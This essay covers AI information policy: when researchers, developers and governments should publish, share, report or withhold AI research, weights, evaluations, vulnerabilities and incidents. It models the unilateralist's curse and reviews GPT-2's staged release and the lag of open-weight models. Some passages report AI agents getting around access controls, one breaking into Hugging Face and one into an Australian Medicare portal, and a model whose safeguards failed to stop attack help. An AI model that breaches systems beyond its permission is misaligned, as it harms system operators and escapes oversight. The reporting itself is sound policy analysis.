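# Coordinating AI information policy among individuals, organisations and governments

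## What AI information policy covers and who makes it

AI information policy is the set of formal and informal rules on what people publish about artificial intelligence, share in confidence, report to authorities or withhold. It covers a doctoral student's choice to post a paper, a company's choice to keep a model's internals private, and a statute that requires a developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) to report an accident to a regulator. Other fields developed such rules earlier. Biologists grade microorganisms by danger, and computer security researchers have procedures for telling a software maker about a flaw before the public. AI researchers mostly published openly. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked them to reconsider this practice. They described AI as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves beneficial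 and harmful ends, and proposed that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks of a result before publishing it.

The policy aims to keep dangerous information from spreading and to make public the information people need for their safety. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, contains a conflict between openness and caution. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that under one of its principles, access should be restricted where misuse is likely and endangers public safety, while under another, research should stay "open and accessible to all". How much the two principles conflict depends a lot on what the information is.

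### Five kinds of information

Research ideas are methods and findings, such as a new way to train a model. Model weights are the numbers that training produces; anyone who has them, the accompanying code and enough hardware can run the model. Evaluation results on dangerous capabilities record whether a model can do things such as break into computers or help design a weapon. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, either in an AI system, such as safeguards that a certain prompt defeats, or in other software that an AI system has examined. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm, or nearly did.

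| Kind | Who usually holds it first | Who could gain if it spreads | Who could suffer if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | A researcher or small team | Other researchers, who build on the idea or find its faults | People exposed to a more dangerous system that someone else builds from it |
| Model weights and code | The developer | Researchers and small firms that cannot afford to train such a model | Targets of misuse; the developer's business |
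| Evaluation results on dangerous capabilities | The developer and its outside testers | Governments, other developers and anyone who must prepare a defence | Targets of an adversary who learns which attack is worth trying |
| Vulnerabilities | Whoever finds the flaw, often an outsider | The maker, who can repair it, and the maker's users | Users, until the repair arrives |
| Incidents | The developer or the victim | Regulators, other developers and possible later victims | The developer's reputation and legal position; the victim, if the account shows others a way in |

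Information about incidents is the hardest to assign to a first holder. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI published its own notice on 21 July, according to an oversight letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives.

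The kinds of information also overlap. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models send details of training only to governments, and information on risks and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. They conceded that a technique for making a model behave well can also make it more capable, which leaves it unclear who should receive the details.

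### Four treatments

Someone who holds such information can publish it, share it in confidence, report it to an authority or withhold it. The best choice depends on the kind of information.

A new method for testing whether a model is safe is a research idea that should be made public, so that outsiders can try to break it before anyone relies on it. Few outsiders seem to do this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and found no independent check of the central claim in any of them. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check extends to 28%, but even 28% would be low for claims about safety.

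A vulnerability is best reported privately at first. In a practice known as coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker, and the two agree on a publication date. Evidence that a model has become good at hacking is best reported to a government authority, which can order further tests or warn the operators of exposed systems. A detailed public account might help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee about advanced cyber models in April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026).

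The case for withholding is clearest for model weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, but Whittlestone and Ovadya note that others thought it was futile or a way to generate publicity.

Most real decisions fall somewhere between these options. Whittlestone and Ovadya break a release down into its content, its timing and its audience, each of which the holder can vary separately. Navaie turns a similar thought into a four-level ladder:

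- full publication;
- publication with the dangerous parts removed;
- access for vetted outsiders;
- delayed release, with an immediate public notice that something is being held back and why.

The model for selective sharing is the drug industry, where companies keep their synthesis routes private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) tended to favour a similar approach, with the broad findings of risk models shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters shared only with trusted technical bodies.

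### Information hazards and the opposite failure

The usual argument for withholding information rests on the concept of an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined this in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, though they can also cause harm.

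Bostrom distinguished several ways information can cause harm, and three matter most here. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and published model weights can be a hazard of this sort. A general idea can also be dangerous without the data. The idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared weapons programme needs, and a training method could work the same way for a well-funded laboratory. Least obviously, a publication can cause harm by drawing attention to a potent attack. An adversary has a vast number of possible attacks to consider, and singling one out shortens the search even if every fact in the publication was already public. A dangerous-capability result can therefore do harm even with all its technical detail removed.

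None of this is a general case for secrecy. Bostrom catalogued the harms but did not try to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. In many cases, he wrote, the best response to a hazard is no response. Clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to draw attention to it, and restrictions on information have often served special interests.

The opposite failure occurs when a developer withholds information that the public or the people at risk need. For example, on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the access controls of an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The message went to a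 public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The three-month delay in the headlines is counted from the intrusion, but OpenAI had known about it for less than six weeks when it told Services Australia. Services Australia took another five days to alert the national cyber security centre, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well. Officials believe that the agent reached no personal medical records, and OpenAI has said that the actions were unintended and that it is cooperating. Still, for several weeks the operator of a government system did not know what the developer knew about it. Information hazards do not explain the silence, because a private warning to the operator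 would not have helped an attacker.

Ordinary incentives may explain much of this silence. The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* named legal liability, because a company that documents a risk may be creating evidence against itself and, without some protection, has strong reasons to suppress what it knows. Outsiders can also struggle to tell the two failures apart, because a developer can hide embarrassing information by calling it dangerous. Navaie warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity", and proposes that a named committee sign a public log entry for every restriction. The entry would give the category of the material and a date for reconsidering the restriction, but not the material itself.

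### Who decides, and what they can enforce

Individual researchers have the most direct control over their own work but the least influence over what others do. They can decline to write up a result, or to start the research, but cannot stop a colleague from publishing it or a stranger from finding it independently. When several people have the same result, the one least worried about publishing it decides for all of them, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

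Developers can discipline staff, guard weights, review papers before release and cut off customers. They cannot bind a competitor, and they can change their own rules whenever they choose. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, together with six reports. This adds to the public record, but OpenAI could withdraw the scheme at any time. Developers' commitments to inform governments also tend to be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 50% on sharing information with peers and governments because the text relied on words such as "may" and "aim to".

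Because researchers want their papers accepted, conferences and journals can demand code, data or a statement of risks and reject papers that lack them. They have no power over a company that skips peer review and posts its findings on its own website. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to one of the largest machine-learning conferences, argues that organisers have neglected the power they do have. According to the paper, researchers in most of machine learning are expected to disclose more when their claims are more consequential, but the reverse is often true for claims about the safety of the most capable models.

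An industry body can set terms of membership and enforce them by excluding companies that break them, which works only if members get something worth keeping. Kolt and colleagues use the same logic in their reporting scheme. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive any, though a company that prefers secrecy to membership can stay out.

National authorities can require or forbid disclosure and penalise those who refuse to comply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American precedents for forbidding disclosure: the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government block publication of patent applications with national security implications. The paper proposes that researchers doing high-risk AI work submit their results to an authority before publication.

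Officials can compel disclosure only as far as a statute allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover the recent misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents. The power to compel also depends on who is asking, and a request from a member of Congress does not have the force of a subpoena. When Casar wrote to OpenAI for the logs of the July break-in, the company answered without supplying them, and in his second letter he could do little more than call the answer "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

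Groups of states range from informal summits to the European Union, which has its own enforcement powers. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the Union market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). That power applies only within the Union market, and a recall cannot delete weights that people have already downloaded. Most other groups lack such a power and depend on each member government to carry out its commitments domestically.

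### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

Individual researchers noticed the lack of coordination fairly early. In *Needed*, a short post on a forum for alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy (2020) observed that work meant to make AI safer sometimes produces results that would also make it more capable. She asked what criteria should decide whether to publish such a result and whom a researcher should consult. For results that look dangerous, she asked whether to share them within a narrow circle, and which one, and whether anyone should run secret experiments on them, and of what kind. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to answer these questions alone. Organisations might already have internal policies, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them.

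Her argument for coordination applies even when nobody is careless. Actors who each make a reasonable choice on their own can still end up in what she called a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can improve the situation by changing course alone. Suppose two groups each hold half of a useful safety result, and each believes that publishing its half alone would help a reckless competitor more than it would help safety. Each is right to keep quiet as long as the other does, even though both would prefer to swap halves.

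The sharpest disagreement in the comments was over who should write the policy. One commenter thought it unwise for the AI safety community to decide what to withhold without the wider machine-learning community, whose work was a large part of the subject. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for other alignment researchers who shared her assumptions. She considered most of what the wider community did actively harmful, and wanted to withhold information from that community more than from the general public. She saw writing rules that everyone could accept as a separate task for other people.

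The reply works for the problem Kosoy had set herself, because a small group can agree to keep its own ideas private without asking anyone's permission. But it covers only one of the five kinds of information, and it doesn't help a government that wants to hear about an incident or a laboratory outside the group that is close to the same idea. Kosoy also accepted that the policy would be entirely voluntary. The most she hoped for was "soft enforcement", in which people who pledged to follow the rules would earn more trust and perhaps access to unpublished work.

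Other commenters doubted that secrecy would hold, or that anyone could classify surprising results in advance. One cited the American activist Howard Morland, whose magazine article on the hydrogen bomb the Department of Energy tried to stop in 1979. The department's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already printed some of the supposed secrets, and the attempt at censorship suggested to readers that Morland was at least partly right. The same commenter thought that AI insights might be easier to hide because the field has too many papers for anyone to read, and advised researchers in doubt to talk to several senior colleagues before publishing. That would help within an organisation, but the commenter conceded that the decision would then pass from the person with the laxest standards to the organisation with the laxest standards.

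## Why the least cautious actor decides what is released

A group can release something harmful even when all its members mean well and nearly all are careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained how the unilateralist's curse causes this. The curse arises when several actors hold the same item, any of them can release it alone, and each acts on a separate estimate of whether release would do more good than harm. The estimates differ because they contain errors, and the actor with the most favourable one decides for everybody.

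Bostrom and colleagues first imagine a group of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The paper treats the 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb as a similar case. By then probably four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. But the staff of *The Progressive* thought that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the help it might give to other countries' weapons programmes, so the magazine printed Howard Morland's article.

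A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. If many bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much. But a bidder who gets it wrong loses their own money, while the harm from a mistaken release falls on everyone.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose N actors each decide whether to release an item. Its true value, V, is positive if release would help the world on balance and negative if it would hurt. Each actor sees only V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and releases the item if the sum is above zero. All of them want what is best for everyone, so the model leaves out commercial reasons to publish or withhold.

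When V is negative, let p be the probability that a single actor's error is large enough to make release look good. The item stays private only if all N actors avoid this mistake, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them releases it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an item has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor wrongly favours release when their error exceeds +1, which has a probability of 15.9%. The chance that at least one actor releases the item is 58% with 5 actors, 82% with 10 and 97% with 20.

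Nobody in this example is reckless or biased, and the average of the 20 estimates would probably be close to −1. A larger group makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also raises the highest estimate, which triggers the release. If there is no limit to how wrong an actor can be, the chance of release approaches 100% as the group grows.

The formula also treats each actor's decision as final, but someone who keeps a secret can decide to reveal it at any time. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded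 that he had overestimated the German threat.

### Majority vote and unanimity

The curse comes from the rule that any one actor can release the item. Other rules produce different errors. The table shows how often a group of five actors makes the wrong decision under each rule, for a harmful item worth −1 and a good item worth +1.

| Rule for five actors | Chance of releasing the harmful item | Chance of suppressing the good item |
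|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates harmful releases, but it gives every actor a veto, so the most pessimistic actor decides for everybody. That actor can block beneficial releases, just as the least cautious actor can make harmful ones when anyone may release. Bostrom and colleagues count unilateral blocking as part of the unilateralist's curse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

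The two errors are equally likely, but one may do more harm than the other. Someone who fears catastrophic misuse might accept losing many good publications to prevent one bad one. In this example, requiring unanimity instead of a majority prevents about 3 releases per 100 harmful items and suppresses about 55 more per 100 good items. If harmful and good items are equally common, a wrongful release would have to do roughly 18 times as much harm as a wrongful suppression for unanimity to be the better rule. That is plausible for a method of making a pandemic pathogen, but much less so for a typical machine-learning paper.

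Suppressing information can also do damage in the area it is meant to protect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the apparent discovery in 2013 of a new type of botulinum toxin. The discoverers got permission to publish without depositing the genetic sequence, because no antitoxin existed yet. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The discoverers had censored themselves without anyone vetoing publication, and the secrecy delayed the discovery that they had misjudged the danger.

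### When the assumptions fail

The 58% figure assumes that the actors' errors are independent, which is unlikely among AI researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same people. Suppose that half the variance in each actor's error comes from a source that all five share. The chance that someone releases the harmful item falls from 58% to about 41%, because the five actors now behave more like one. But the error rate of a majority vote rises from 3% to about 11%, because a shared mistake can mislead most of the voters at once. If the five share their errors completely, every rule in the table gives a 16% chance of release. Correlation therefore weakens both the curse and its main remedy, though *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), notes that majority voting can tolerate some correlation.

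Systematic bias is a separate problem from the unilateralist's curse. If everyone in a field is too optimistic about release, even a lone actor will release too much. If everyone is too pessimistic, the curse can help by offsetting the excess caution, though the working paper suggests this may be rare.

Actors may also learn from each other's silence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that an actor's choice only matters if nobody else publishes. Suppose five researchers each get a private signal of whether a paper would be beneficial. Each signal is correct 75% of the time, and each researcher publishes if their signal is favourable. A researcher with a favourable signal should therefore reason as if the other four had stayed silent, which would mean that all four had unfavourable signals. If beneficial and harmful papers are equally common,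 one favourable signal against four unfavourable ones leaves less than a 4% chance that the paper is beneficial, so the researcher should not publish.

But if everyone stays silent whatever they privately think, silence reveals nothing, and a researcher with a favourable indication should publish after all. In the stable outcome, such a researcher publishes only some of the time. Under the essay's formula, the probability is about 15% in a group of 15. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own indication, and adding more researchers hardly changes the 43% figure. The group also fails to publish a good paper 18% of the time. A majority vote of the same 15 people would make either mistake less than 2% of the time.

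It is uncertain whether real organisations reason like this. The essay cites research on US federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. Those firms had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions, whereas a laboratory with a dangerous result may never have faced such a decision. Silence from other laboratories is also informative only if they have the result, because a laboratory that hasn't found it is silent too.

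Unequal expertise makes the problem worse, because the least informed actor is the most likely to make a large error. Suppose four experts have errors half as large as those in the main example. At least one of them releases the harmful item 9% of the time. If a fifth actor joins whose errors are twice as large as in the main example, the figure rises to 37%. The experts' knowledge restrains the newcomer only if the newcomer listens to them. If the same five actors decided by majority vote, they would release the item about 0.1% of the time.

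A release that can be partly reversed is just as likely to happen but does less harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies for AI models using a mathematical cost-benefit model. A developer can monitor and withdraw a model that it hosts, so the paper's baseline adds a one-time penalty only for releasing weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before an open-weight release (one that lets anyone download and run the model) matters more because the release is irreversible. If withdrawal undid four-fifths of the harm in the main example, the expected loss with five actors would fall from 0.58 to 0.12. Some of the problem would remain, since harm can occur before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may keep releasing and withdrawing the same thing.

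Withholding is usually easier to reverse than release, since a developer can publish next year what it kept back this year. This is a fair argument for leaning towards caution with model weights. However, Commey shows that if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, delay mostly hurts the defenders.

### Remedies and what they require

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity and suggest several ways to apply it. Under this principle, someone who wants to serve the common good and could release or block a piece of information alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's expected bias.

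The actors can pool their information. If the five actors in the main example act on the average of their estimates, they release the harmful item only 1.3% of the time, which is better than a vote. To do this, they have to know who the others are, and two laboratories working privately on the same method may not know about each other. A laboratory would also have to show its rivals the result, which may be the disclosure it was worried about. And people who have seen the same evidence often disagree.

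An actor who cannot consult anyone can require a higher estimated value before releasing something, much as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than they think the lot is worth. Bostrom and colleagues find that, when the values of items and the errors in estimating them both follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold for release is an estimate of about 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, rather than zero. For four actors and an item worth −1, this cuts the chance of release from 50% to 9%, though the group then fails to release an item worth +1 about 6% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations, since the value of a release rarely comes as a single number. A company could still apply a rough version by requiring a clear margin of benefit whenever it suspects that several competitors have the same result.

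Voting needs less agreement about the facts, but someone has to decide who votes. Limiting the vote to those who could release the item is simple, but it excludes the people the release would affect. It also excludes anyone who didn't do the research because they thought it was a bad idea, which biases the vote towards release. Outsiders, however, may be unable to judge a secret without learning it. Bostrom and colleagues think there is a case for excluding participants who want a vote but intend to release the item whatever the result. Excluding them would be fair to the others but wouldn't stop the release. Expert panels have voted on publication in biology, but AI developers would first have to agree to be bound by the result.

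Someone who can't organise a vote can imagine one, and release the item only if they think a majority would approve. How well this works depends on how accurately they predict other people's views, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

Finally, actors can defer to an existing law, custom or institution, or help to create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse. Neither arrangement had the force of law, so each relied on a community small enough to agree and willing to comply. National laws can bind people who would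 not comply voluntarily, but the curse still applies between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it.

### From the laxest person to the laxest organisation

Consulting senior colleagues, as the commenter under Kosoy's post advised, pools judgement on a small scale. This is well worth doing, even if it only shifts the decision from the least cautious person to the least cautious organisation. Suppose 20 researchers, five in each of four organisations, all have the harmful result from the main example. If each acts alone, someone releases it 97% of the time. If each organisation decides by internal majority vote and errors are independent, at least one organisation releases it 12% of the time.

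But colleagues tend to think alike. If the members of each organisation share their errors completely, each organisation acts like a single person, and the figure is 50%. The risk also rises with the number of organisations. If 20 organisations each hold an internal vote among five independent people, the chance that at least one releases the result is 47%. Internal review therefore helps most when reviewers are willing to disagree and few organisations have the result. The commenter also expected organisations to become defensive about sharing their work, including safety-relevant work, which would make pooling between them harder. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for developers, policymakers and experts to coordinate their decisions on open-weight models, and warns against "disconnected efforts that create blind spots and loopholes".

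Biology has a possible example of the problem at this level. A research team ordered DNA fragments by mail and assembled them into a working horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Two leading journals rejected the write-up before PLOS One published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). The rejections may have been unrelated to safety. But authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so a strict policy at two journals achieves little if a third is more relaxed.

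### Is conformity a good principle?

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, opposes the principle and cites people who did great good by acting on their own judgement, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It mainly argues that people already defer too much, out of loyalty or fear of punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. On this view, anyone who wants something withheld should argue from the specific harm its release would do.

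Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They admit that the principle might well have done net harm if everyone had followed it in the past, and in the 2013 version they called it embarrassing that it seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They add that strong pressures to conform may once have held back independent action so much that the curse was a useful offset. If those pressures persist, removing the curse alone could make things worse. They suspect that the pressures have weakened in modern science, which rewards originality, but they give no measurements to show this.

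In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often keep the problem in check. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI, though not the AI of the time, in all three categories. These criteria seem a better guide than a general rule of deference. A paper that other researchers will test before anyone builds on it needs less protection from the curse than model weights that anyone can use the day they are released.

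The principle can also be misused by anyone who wants to bury a result, since they can call its publication unilateral. But a reviewer who blocks a paper that everyone else would publish is acting just as unilaterally as an author who publishes one that everyone else would withhold. Someone who invokes the principle in good faith should be willing to ask what the others think and to accept publication if they favour it.

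The principle also does not require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for deferring to a group is "comply in action, defy in thought", and a commenter on the LessWrong post proposed something similar, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Separating thought from action is useful because votes and pooled estimates work best when people form their views independently. Pressure to agree makes their errors more alike, so the group loses much of the benefit of consulting them.

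The principle fits whistleblowing badly. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues respond that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have approved. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued more simply that many of the insiders were involved in what the papers exposed, so the assumption that everyone was serving the common good had failed. An employee who knows that an AI developer has concealed a serious incident is in a similar position, because polling the colleagues responsible would be a poor way to judge whether the people at risk should know.

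## How long one organisation can hold back a result, and what it pays

How long an organisation can delay others by holding back a result depends largely on how soon they find it on their own, rebuild it from hints or get hold of a leaked copy.

### How withheld results get out

When several groups with similar skills and equipment work on the same problem, they are likely to find the same result independently. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance per month of finding a withheld result and releasing it. The result then has a 74% chance of staying private for six months if there is one rival, but only a 5% chance if there are ten independent rivals. Better security doesn't help, because the rivals find the result through their own work.

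Knowing that a method works saves a rival much of the trial and error, even without the details. A security fix gives a similar hint, since it points to the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an example from October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings. Firefox's developers publish the code of their fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

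A leak exposes the full result. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Security can prevent leaks, but it does little to stop others from rediscovering a result and only slightly more to limit the hints a developer gives whenever it demonstrates a product.

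Researchers who want to publish often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is good advice for a field writing a common policy, but a single laboratory can't choose for the field. If ten others are going to publish anyway, a laboratory that withholds its result loses the credit and prevents very little.

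### What a delay is worth

A delay is useful if defenders use the time better than attackers do. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for judging this, publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new insight mainly helps strong teams that had come close to finding it, code helps weaker teams that could not have written it, and weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

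Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the threat, enough of them work on it, and a remedy exists that people will adopt without too much burden. Software largely meets these conditions. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own, so keeping quiet about it protects people less.

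In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare much of AI to locks rather than software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Automatic detection of AI-generated material is of limited help, because an attacker can train a model to evade the detector, and screening every telephone call for fake voices would require surveillance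 and produce false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

This analysis predates AI models that are good at breaking into computers. These models attack software, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered the easiest thing to repair. Delaying the release of such a model lets defenders run it on their own systems and repair the flaws it finds before attackers have an equivalent, but only if the developer gives them access during the delay. Software also looks harder to defend than it did in 2020 if an attacker can exploit a repair before it reaches users, as in the Firefox case.

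### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known attempt by a developer to gain time in this way. In February, OpenAI announced the model, which could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own report, lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as the misuses OpenAI feared.

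OpenAI released the remaining versions in steps, a practice known as staged release. A model with 355 million parameters, or weights, came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases OpenAI studied possible harms with outside partners and watched for misuse. In August it said it expected to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan.

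OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also drew on computer security to argue against it. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively. Many of them thought the model was nothing special. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them.

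Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to show that the delay was futile. They trained their own version of GPT-2 and published it in August, about ten weeks before OpenAI released the full model. They reasoned that if they could do it, someone malicious could too. Gokaslan also pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month.

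Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had already announced in June that he had built a copy of the full model and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he was thinking about later models. He reasoned that if outsiders always undid a developer's delay within months, developers would stop delaying, and the field would have no habit of caution when it built something that needed it. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original, so little may have been lost by withholding it. A copy was available by the end of August anyway, because two students at Brown decided to publish theirs. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, although the Brown students might reply that no harm came of it.

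When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions. It admitted that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate a model without its help. It also found that detectors were more accurate when trained on the output of larger models, which slightly favours release.

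The absence of visible misuse is weak evidence for either side, because it fits both a model that was harmless from the start and a delay that worked. The experiment did show that a developer can slow down without much commercial harm, though few people were paying for language models at the time. A public copy of similar size appeared six months after the announcement, which gave a first rough measurement of how long such a delay lasts.

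### How long a delay lasts now

Few students could copy a frontier model (one of the most capable) today, but well-funded companies publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly shows how long a closed developer's restraint keeps a capability from becoming widely available.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

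The lag in hacking ability matters more for safety and seems to be longer. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

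Epoch's newer estimate, from October 2026, puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

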